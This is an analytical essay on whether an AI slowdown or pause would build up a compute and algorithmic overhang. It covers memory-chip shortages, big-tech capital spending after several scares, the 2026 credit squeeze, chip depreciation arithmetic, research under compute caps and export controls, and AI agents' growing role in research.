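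IDC attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand, and says manufacturers have worsened it by deliberately putting profit ahead of volume. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that all three large manufacturers acknowledge favouring high-bandwidth memory, and that SK Hynix has done so at the expense of ordinary DRAM.

The slump may also have had an indirect effect by making manufacturers cautious. In a December 2025 Reuters report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a memory executive said companies were wary of building too much in case demand faded and left the new capacity idle. Companies that had lost billions two years earlier had good reason to worry. Samsung has responded by moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, which shifts some of the risk to its customers.

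The spending cuts probably help explain why the industry had little spare capacity in 2025. AI demand explains most of the shortage's severity and nearly all of its persistence. There would still have been a shortage without the slump, though it would probably have started somewhat later and been milder.

### Why one slump left a surplus and the other a shortage

| | Long-distance fibre after 2000 | Memory chips after 2022 |
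|---|---|---|
| What the boom left behind | Cables and ducts | Unsold chips and underused factories |
| How long that lasted | Ducts last for decades | Inventories were back to normal in about a year |
| How quickly companies could cut supply | They could stop building but had no reason to remove cables | They could cut output within about a quarter |
| Time needed to add more | Short on routes with dark fibre, where carriers needed only new equipment | At least two years for new capacity |
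| Demand after the slump | Continued to grow, but far more slowly than investors had expected | Rose sharply because of AI |

The main physical difference between the two cases is that existing cables keep providing service for years after construction stops, while the supply of new memory chips shrinks as soon as a factory slows down.

Demand mattered at least as much. If Internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, it would have filled the other 99 percent of the potential fibre capacity in less than two years. Without the AI boom, the memory market might well have had the ordinary collapse that Handy expected in 2026. So these cases don't show that slumps in long-lived assets always leave a surplus, or that slumps in chips always leave a shortage.

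Installed AI chips resemble fibre in that they would pass to somebody else if their owner went bankrupt. The factories that make new AI chips and the memory for them resemble the memory industry. A market-driven plateau could therefore leave developers with surplus chips at first but limit their ability to buy more later.

How long the surplus would last depends on the life of the chips. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the economist Shane Greenstein says that AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years. Most of the computing power in place at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so if purchases had stopped then, most of it would have remained useful until 2028 or 2030. A slump might extend that life. Owners usually replace working chips because much better ones are available, and in a slump they would have less money and fewer new designs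 to choose from.

If a breakthrough came within the first few years of an AI plateau, a large stock of chips would therefore still be working. Developers could also put them to use faster than carriers could light dark fibre, since most of the chips would already have power and network connections. After a longer slump, many of the chips would be gone, and developers would have to wait for factories. A shortage of memory alone could delay them by two years or more. The executive in the Reuters report expected the current shortage to delay data-centre projects, even though the industry had been through only a brief slump.

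Greenstein doubts that data centres built for training would find other uses, partly because many are far from the people they would serve. A reader of Greenstein's article disagreed, because a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. That reply is convincing for most chatbots. If the reader is right, many of the chips would serve customers during a plateau, and developers would have to outbid those customers to use them for training again. The chips would stand idle or sell very cheaply if Greenstein is right, which could make the jump after a breakthrough larger.

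According to an article in *Transformer*, companies with enough money and conviction to survive a crash could buy compute for a small fraction of its original cost and might even speed up their research. But the crash could frighten off the wider group of investors that developers rely on, and the article predicts that the overall effect would be a delay.

AI funding slumped in the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, but general computing kept improving because AI was a tiny part of its market. AI is now a large enough part of that market that a deep slump would hit the companies that make its chips and memory, many of which are expanding to meet AI demand. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk that this expansion will lead to overcapacity. If an AI plateau began just as the new memory factories opened, memory would become cheap again for a while. Manufacturers would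 then probably cut output and investment, as they did in 2023, and could be short of capacity again if a breakthrough came two or three years later.

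## How AI investment has responded to disappointing results

When demand for memory chips fell in 2022, most of the large manufacturers cut their investment within about a year. If AI companies did the same after disappointing models, money, chips and staff would decline along with progress, and a plateau would build up less of an overhang than a legal pause. The present boom has not included a plateau, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. But three times since late 2024, many people believed that progress was slowing or that companies had ordered too many chips. The largest buyers publish their capital spending (what they pay for buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) every quarter, so we can check whether they cut it.

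### Three scares and the spending that followed

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller gains from pretraining than they had hoped. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Scaling it up had produced much of the progress since 2020. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long advocated larger training runs, said the gains had levelled off.

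In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors feared that good models needed much less compute than they had thought, which would make many of the planned data centres unnecessary, so they were not reacting to disappointing progress. Davern and Pinnuck, two professors writing at the time, thought the crash might be either irrational panic or correct pricing. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht calls it an overreaction and adds that the market had reacted too little to OpenAI's first reasoning models, which gave companies a new use for compute.

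GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was a smaller leap than many people had expected. Leicht reports that policymakers were asking whether it had flopped. Leicht thought OpenAI had given the name to a better product rather than a more capable model, which suggested that the company wanted to earn money from roughly the capabilities it already had.

The table compares spending and plans before and after each scare. "Four companies" means Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

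| Scare | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing pretraining gains, November 2024 | Four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 | In August 2025, they planned more than $400 billion for the coming year |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024 | Alphabet planned $75 billion for 2025, then raised the figure to $85 billion |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four companies planned more than $400 billion for the coming year | In January 2026, they planned more than $640 billion for 2026 |

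The plans from August 2025 come from *Big tech has spent $155bn on AI this year*, a news report published just before GPT-5 came out, and they mix calendar years with Microsoft's financial year. The 2024 total and the 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' disclosures. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' actual spending also rose, from an average of about $62 billion a quarter in 2024 to about $114 billion in the quarter when GPT-5 came out and more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

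Inertia explains part of this, because a company that loses faith in AI can do little about data centres due to open within months. But Alphabet announced its $75 billion plan about a week after the DeepSeek crash, and the plans for 2026 were largely new decisions. The companies then raised those plans during the year, to between $720 billion and $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 total at up to $828 billion by including SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

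These episodes are weak evidence about a plateau, mainly because capabilities kept rising throughout. Reasoning models arrived at almost the same time as the reports about pretraining, and Epoch AI's index has risen faster since then than before. As late as December 2025, Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) described language models as hitting a performance plateau, but much stronger models followed the next year. The episodes show that the biggest companies keep spending through a scare when the technology is still improving, but not what they would do after two years without improvement.

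The response may be different in that case. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that shareholders were growing nervous about companies that were investing nearly all their cash, while one analyst said the companies were in "a game of leapfrog". Such companies keep spending because they fear that a competitor's next model will be much better. If a few generations of models were each hardly better than the last, that fear would fade, and shareholders would have a stronger case for getting their money back.

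### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, doubts about AI began to affect funding as well as share prices. Models were still improving, but lenders worried that the revenue would come too late or go to someone else. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Debt now funds about a third of capital spending on AI. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September.

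Fitzgerald finds that the four largest companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital investment, fell by 70 percent in a year, to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about the four companies' capital investment.

The squeeze has mostly hurt companies that depend on borrowing, above all the "neoclouds", which buy AI chips and rent them out. The yield on debt from CoreWeave, one of the largest, rose above 15 percent. In December, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence cut their forecast for neocloud capital spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. They cut their forecast for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon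 by only 2 percent. They still expect neocloud spending to grow by about 40 percent in 2027, but by less than 10 percent in 2028.

Meanwhile, customers wanted more compute than they could get. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave had sold most of its capacity through 2027, and that its prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9 percent of the time, and it renewed expiring contracts at a 20 percent premium. In a plateau that began with disappointing models, we would instead expect rental prices to fall and chips to sit idle before the banks became alarmed.

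Thoelcke also quotes an investor, Stephanie Link, who now expects $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on data centres by 2030 instead of $7 trillion. The lower forecast amounts to roughly flat spending, since the five companies in the $828 billion total would spend $3.3 trillion if they repeated their 2026 budgets every year from 2027 to 2030. Flat spending would still add a great many chips. TrendForce, a market research firm, has raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth at nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50 percent to 60 percent, which would bring their total to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

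A Wall Street veteran argues in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) that a squeeze on borrowing could even prolong the boom. Companies that cannot borrow enough to overbuild have less to write off later. This matters for overhang because a gentler boom leaves fewer surplus chips when it ends.

### What is already on order

If confidence did collapse, compute would keep arriving for a while. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how long it takes to add compute at different scales.

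| What limits expansion | Typical investment by one AI company | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | About 2 years |
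| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Unless companies cancelled their orders, the last chips ordered during a boom would arrive within about half a year. The last data centres could open two or three years into the slump, and new chip factories even later. The larger the companies that build for AI have become, therefore, the more exposed they are to a change in sentiment.

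Epoch AI uses the same estimates to argue that compute growth will slow even without a slump. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so investors must wait longer to learn whether the last expansion paid off. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made this argument. At that pace the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay that until about 2035.

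Spending so far shows little sign of such a slowdown. The four companies' quarterly total rose by 84 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. There are more signs of one in construction. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a count of at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026 because of problems with power, permits and finance.

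Long lead times also mean that companies must commit money before they know how good the next models will be. Stanciuc (2026) reports a Bloomberg count of the future payments that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised by the end of October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet alone had promised more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. These commitments are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's picture of investors who spend in stages and wait for the result of each one.

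### How binding the commitments are

The $3 trillion is less of a guarantee than it looks. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg count, divides it into $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet started and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some of the leases run for 30 years. Some of the purchases are unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license.

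Companies that overestimated demand could be left paying for leased capacity that is "difficult to shed", according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Oracle's leases generally last 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that its customers' contracts may not last as long. When a power supply in New Mexico fell behind schedule, Oracle notified the developer that events beyond its control might excuse it from some obligations. But people familiar with the project's loan said that Oracle would have to pay the rent even if the site never got electricity, according to 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

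Yet long leases spread the payments over many years. If the $1.3 trillion falls due evenly over 17 years, the middle of Oracle's range, it comes to about $76 billion a year, or about a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital in 2026. The $1.9 trillion in purchases could make it much harder for the companies to cut spending in the next few years, but the timing of the promised spending is unclear, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). To estimate how far spending could fall in a bad year, we would need to know how much of these commitments falls due each year and how much it costs to cancel them.

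A data centre lease also need not include the chips. A company that loses confidence can pay the rent on the building and leave some of the halls empty. Its installed compute would then stop growing even though it honoured every lease. But if a breakthrough came, the company could order chips and have them running in about half a year, because it would already have the site and power supply, which take two or three years to secure. Empty halls with electricity are therefore an unused input too, and figures on chip purchases would not include them.

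The big companies' promises also keep smaller ones building. According to Axios, suppliers and developers borrow against those promises, so they can build capacity before the big companies have paid anything. In July, a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) described some of the large companies as guaranteeing the bills of customers with weaker finances. Construction could therefore continue after a smaller company ran into trouble, because the company that guaranteed its bills would have to pay them.

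Contracts with weaker companies are easier to get out of. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British neocloud, and could reportedly cancel it if Nscale fails to finance a site in West Virginia or delivers it late. In a credit squeeze, many builders would miss such deadlines, and their customers could leave without breaching their contracts. Leicht's claim that the funding to build compute for the next few years "is mostly committed anyways" is probably right for the biggest companies but much less certain for the neoclouds.

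### Training budgets and cheap compute

AI developers can cut training and research much faster than cloud companies can cut data centres. A developer can quickly cancel its next large training run, but a data centre built to serve customers needs years of use to pay for itself, and its owner will keep it running as long as the revenue covers electricity and upkeep. On this view, a slump would mainly hurt data centre owners. Rents would fall, and any research team that still had money could afford more compute than before. The team could also return quickly to large training runs once a new method appeared, much as it could after a legal pause.

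But training budgets have become harder to cut. Anthropic's draft documents for a stock market listing reportedly show more than $500 billion in commitments for compute and infrastructure. A developer that must pay for its chips whether or not it trains on them saves little by cancelling a run, unless it can use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. In a slump, there would be less demand for both. Some developers would therefore keep training because they had already committed to paying for the chips, and research would fall less than their share prices.

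How long they could do that depends on revenue. Mills reports that Anthropic's free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent over the previous quarter. A developer in that position can pay for research without investors. If customers also lost interest, as in the harsher kind of plateau, it would have to choose between funding research and paying its bills. In Chatham House's crash scenario, AI companies downsize, raise prices and turn to military contracts. A company doing all three would probably give low priority to research on distant breakthroughs.

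### Whether a crash would break the growth of investment and recruitment

The writer Benjamin Todd warned that AI shares could crash, and a reader replied that the consequences for the technology might be worse than after the dot-com crash. The reader argued that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in algorithmic progress, which in turn depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would disrupt the growth in investment, and probably the growth in people, so progress would slow. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, since a shortage of capital would hardly have held Apple back in 2017, when it had more than $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it.

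Todd agreed that AI capabilities would improve much more slowly if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down, but said shares could crash without investment falling much, because the big technology companies have steady revenue from other businesses. Todd added that this had seemed more plausible when the post first appeared, before so much of the spending relied on debt. Todd also replied that past investment had already "baked in" a lot of growth. If companies cut capital spending today, the effect on compute might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader had not considered this and came to think it less likely that lower investment and weaker capabilities would reinforce each other.

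Events since then have weakened Todd's point about steady revenue, because the big companies now spend nearly all the cash they generate and borrow as well. Todd's point about past investment is now stronger, because the companies have promised to invest much more. But it applies better to a financial crash than to a plateau. Todd expects new advances to arrive during the couple of years when compute is still growing. If diminishing returns caused the slump, those advances might not come, and investors would have reason to cut more deeply because the additional chips had not produced better models.

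The exchange did not settle the claim about recruitment, and none of the three scares tests it, because investment rose through all of them. Leicht thinks developers would lose only some of their talent in a crash, because many researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries". That seems right about people who joined before the boom, but less so about those who came for the pay. If nobody new joined AI research for two years but few people left, the field would stop growing and still have nearly all its experience when a breakthrough came. Layoffs would do more lasting damage, so the number of researchers leaving the field would be the main figure to track in a slump.

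### How deep a slump must be before installed compute shrinks

Like the pool of researchers, the supply of installed chips builds up over time, but chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than researchers stop being useful. In an example with hypothetical numbers, companies have 100 units of compute installed, buy another 100 each year, and retire 20 percent of what they had at the start of that year.

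| Purchases | Installed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100 a year | 180 | 244 | 295 |
| Fall to 50 | 130 | 154 | 173 |
| Fall to 30 | 110 | 118 | 124 |
| Fall to 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fall to 10 | 90 | 82 | 76 |
| Stay at 100 for one year, then fall to 10 | 180 | 154 | 133 |

If purchases fall by 70 percent, to 30 units a year, installed compute still grows by about a quarter in three years. Companies retire 20 units a year, so in this example installed compute shrinks only if purchases fall by more than 80 percent. The last row includes orders that companies placed before the slump. With one more year of normal deliveries, they end up with a third more compute than they started with, even though purchases then drop by 90 percent.

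The threshold depends on how quickly owners retire their chips. If they retired a third each year, as they might if chips lasted about three years, purchases would have to fall by only two thirds to reach it. If they retired a tenth, the fall would have to be 90 percent. Alphabet assumes in its accounts that servers and networking equipment last six years, which suggests a retirement rate below 20 percent a year. Owners keep chips even longer during a shortage. According to Thoelcke, CoreWeave's chief executive expects Nvidia chips the company bought four years ago to bring in more next year than in any year so far. That is evidence of strong demand in 2026, and those prices may not hold in a slump.

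For installed compute to shrink, spending has to fall further than purchases do, because each dollar buys more performance every year. At the 49 percent annual improvement Epoch AI has measured, buying 20 units in the year after the slump began would cost as much as 13 units had the year before. A company could therefore cut its chip budget by 87 percent and keep its installed compute from shrinking. The improvement would probably slow in a deep slump, though chipmakers with unsold stock might also cut their prices.

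The same arithmetic gives a somewhat lower threshold for the actual stock at the end of 2025. That stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which companies had bought 13 million that year. If owners retire 20 percent a year, they need to buy about 4 million a year to keep the stock level, so purchases would have to fall by about 70 percent before the stock stopped growing. Since most of the chips were less than a year old, fewer would be retired at first, and purchases would have to fall further.

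Past slumps have rarely gone that far. Investment in telecoms halved after 2000, and SK Hynix planned to cut its spending by just over half in 2023.

Rapid growth protects installed compute from shrinking, however, and that protection fades once growth stops. In the example, companies that kept buying 100 units a year would have 295 units after three years and would retire 59 of them in the next. A fall in purchases of just over 41 percent would then be enough to shrink installed compute. A slump as large as the telecoms crash would do this if it followed a few years of flat spending instead of interrupting a boom.

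## Whether research continues when compute stops growing

Even if installed compute stopped growing, researchers could use their existing chips to look for better methods. Algorithmic improvements, like chips, can therefore accumulate during a slowdown. A method that halves the compute needed for a result is worth as much as a second set of chips, and it doesn't wear out when unused.

How much piles up depends on whether researchers need ever larger experiments to find new methods, and on whether those methods pay off only in larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme case in which they pay off only at scale. With T for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms, capability C is:

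C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability here only while there is enough training compute to use them. Under the more common assumption, C = A · T, they help at any scale.

Suppose A and T both start at 1 and a law caps T at that level. When the cap ends, T rises to 4. In the first two rows of the table, researchers raised A to 4 while the cap was in force. In the last row, they could not improve A without larger runs.

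| | Capability before the cap | Just before the cap ends | After training compute rises fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods work at any scale | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| New methods pay off only in larger runs | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Researchers need larger runs to find new methods | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If new methods work at any scale, capability keeps rising under the cap and jumps fourfold when the cap ends. If they help only in larger runs, the cap seems to work perfectly because capability stays flat, but capability jumps sixteenfold when the cap ends.

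### How far better methods depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where past gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which matches the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites.

They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's language models use, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so that method exaggerates progress. Including published estimates for the innovations they did not test brought the total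 to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives an early version of the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. These two changes made up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

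The extrapolation is long because the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A modest error in the measured trend would therefore change the result a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. According to one estimate it cites, these were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

If the finding holds, it affects overhang in two opposite ways. Researchers under a cap would overlook some valuable methods because those methods look unimpressive in small runs, which would make the overhang smaller. But the methods they did find could help much more after the cap was lifted than in any test permitted under it. If regulators asked developers how much they had learned during a pause, the developers might honestly give an estimate that was far too low.

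*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because companies were making their runs larger. Under a long cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work at the permitted size. Capability would then rise more during the pause, and fewer of the gains would arrive at once when it ended.

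### Research with a fixed amount of compute

Researchers also need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

When the compute used for experiments (E) grows steadily, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E, where λ sets how strongly research responds to experiment compute and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The estimate of this ratio used for OpenAI is 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows.

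If E stops growing, research continues, but each further gain of the same percentage takes longer. The authors estimate that algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose β is 1, so that a fixed amount of compute adds the same absolute amount to A every year. Two years of research with flat compute would then improve algorithms about 3.5-fold, as much as one year did before, compared with about 12-fold over two years at the old pace.

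The paper applies its model to the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the time a person would need for software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI forecasts that growth in its computing budget will slow from about 2028, and under that forecast the model predicts a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

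Including human researchers in the equation makes little difference. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would slow by 45 percent instead of 50 percent. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually fall to about a tenth of its old rate. According to the paper, hiring would probably slow along with compute because the same investment pays for both, which supports the view that inputs fall together in a market slump.

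Their evidence about experiment compute is weaker than their evidence about training compute. They found that larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, have longer time horizons, and that the relationship is fairly steady over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. This doesn't show whether researchers with few chips can still find new methods. In their main model, they assume that experiment compute is the only input to research, which rules out AI systems improving themselves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips.

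### Whether researchers can replace compute

If a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month hires another 100 researchers but buys no more chips, the effect on progress depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. If it can, the larger staff will speed up progress by designing better experiments and learning more from small ones. If the two are useful only in combination, half the staff will be waiting for chips and progress will not speed up.

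In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which of these is closer to the truth. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. They compared pay and the price of compute with the amount of research compute per employee. If a laboratory buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to pay, it can presumably use compute in place of employees, and vice versa.

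The measure, called the elasticity of substitution, was 2.58 in their basic version. This means that a 10 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute would lead a laboratory to use about 28 percent more compute per employee, so in this version compute and labour are good substitutes. The other version measures compute by the number of experiments it can support near the size of the largest training runs. There the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be nearly useless without extra experiments.

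The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most laboratories' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In one calculation, the later paper on time horizons assumes that training takes only a tenth of the total. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one near zero could be badly wrong.

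The disagreement matters a great deal once AI systems can do research. With an elasticity above 1, a company could make up for a shortage of chips by running more AI reasoning on the chips it has, and progress could become explosive if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity near zero, the need to run experiments would soon limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this limit as separate from a shortage of training compute, and a law could impose either without the other.

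A cap on the size of training runs would let laboratories run more near-frontier experiments. Normally, frontier runs grow along with the stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run stays about the same. If a cap froze the size of the largest run while research compute tripled each year, the laboratory could run three times as many such experiments after one year and nine times as many after two. The version of the model that predicts the least research progress when compute is scarce therefore implies that research could speed up under a cap, at least for methods that work at the permitted size.

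### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Chinese AI laboratories have worked with restricted access to chips for four years. In October 2022, the United States barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. A year later it extended the ban to the H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. The company reported that the final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had reported 30.8 million on better chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model of broadly similar quality released five months earlier. DeepSeek reduced chip time partly through a design that uses only part of the model for each word, and partly by programming around the slow connections between chips. We would expect the second kind of work from engineers who cannot buy better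 hardware.

The elevenfold difference between DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's model does not show that restrictions sped up research, because Meta's model was not the most efficient design available. V3 was also large by historical standards. Its training took on the order of 10²⁴ operations, around a hundred times the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about research limited to small experiments.

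Chinese laboratories also had several ways around the restrictions.

- **Stockpiles.** The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began.
- **Rented chips.** The controls apply mainly to shipments, and Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries. Epoch AI notes that cloud providers rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is enough for a training run of about V3's size.
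- **Distillation.** A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one and so benefit from research that somebody else did with far more compute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models.

The Chinese case is a poor guide to a worldwide halt because Chinese labs could distill models that were ahead of their own, and in a worldwide halt nobody would be ahead. The case is more relevant to a cap that binds only some countries.

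The controls have kept changing. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department moved to reviewing such sales case by case. As a result, nobody can compare several years of Chinese research done under one fixed limit.

Chinese developers have progressed quickly but have not taken the lead. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the research judgment of 20 models and left three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, out of its trend because none was at the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. This evidence suggests that restricted compute slows a laboratory, but that it can still find and use many new methods.

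### AI systems as researchers and as users of compute

AI systems now do part of the research, so a laboratory's supply of labour depends partly on its chips. *TasteVal* measures how well AI systems choose experiments. Each system proposes experiments on eight problems, such as selecting training data, and interprets the results. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments on one H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

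Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the experts with 2.3 times less experiment compute (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months and is not accelerating. That suggests AI systems' ability to reach known kinds of solution with little compute is improving faster than their ability to find better ones.

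Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found that none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may be part of the reason. Most good submissions combined or adapted known techniques. The tasks also had quick, reliable scoring. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half.

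These results support the view that thinking can replace some experiments, but only at small scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an AI researcher confined to one chip would miss the methods that have mattered most.

The savings also exclude the compute used for thinking. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 hours on the chip cost $100, so running the AI agents accounted for nearly two thirds of the total. Making an earlier model think longer between experiments raised its efficiency by 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, though the efficiency gain was within the margin of error.

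OpenAI's researchers are using AI agents much more. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By October it was $2,400, according to the company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. At $2.50 an hour each, $2,400 a day would rent 40 H100s around the clock, but the agents probably need fewer because list prices include a profit margin.

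The agents still depend heavily on people. In October they completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

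Evidence from Google DeepMind also suggests that compute drives progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI has automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. However, The News International reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Companies are adding chips and AI agents at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes, and a slowdown in chip purchases would be the first good test.

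### What would pile up in each slowdown

The equation from the paper on time horizons gives a rough estimate of how much methods could improve during a two-year slowdown. The table assumes that β is 1, λ is 0.95, and algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year before the slowdown. The amounts of experiment compute are illustrative.

| Slowdown | Researchers | Compute for experiments | Improvement in algorithms over two years |
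|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Stay | Triples each year | 9.6-fold |
| Plateau in which existing products still sell | Mostly stay | Stays flat | 3.5-fold |
| Market slump | Some lose their jobs | Halves at the start | 2.3-fold |
| Deep market slump | Many lose their jobs | Falls by 90 percent | 1.3-fold |
| Ban on capability research | Move to other work or leave | None | None |

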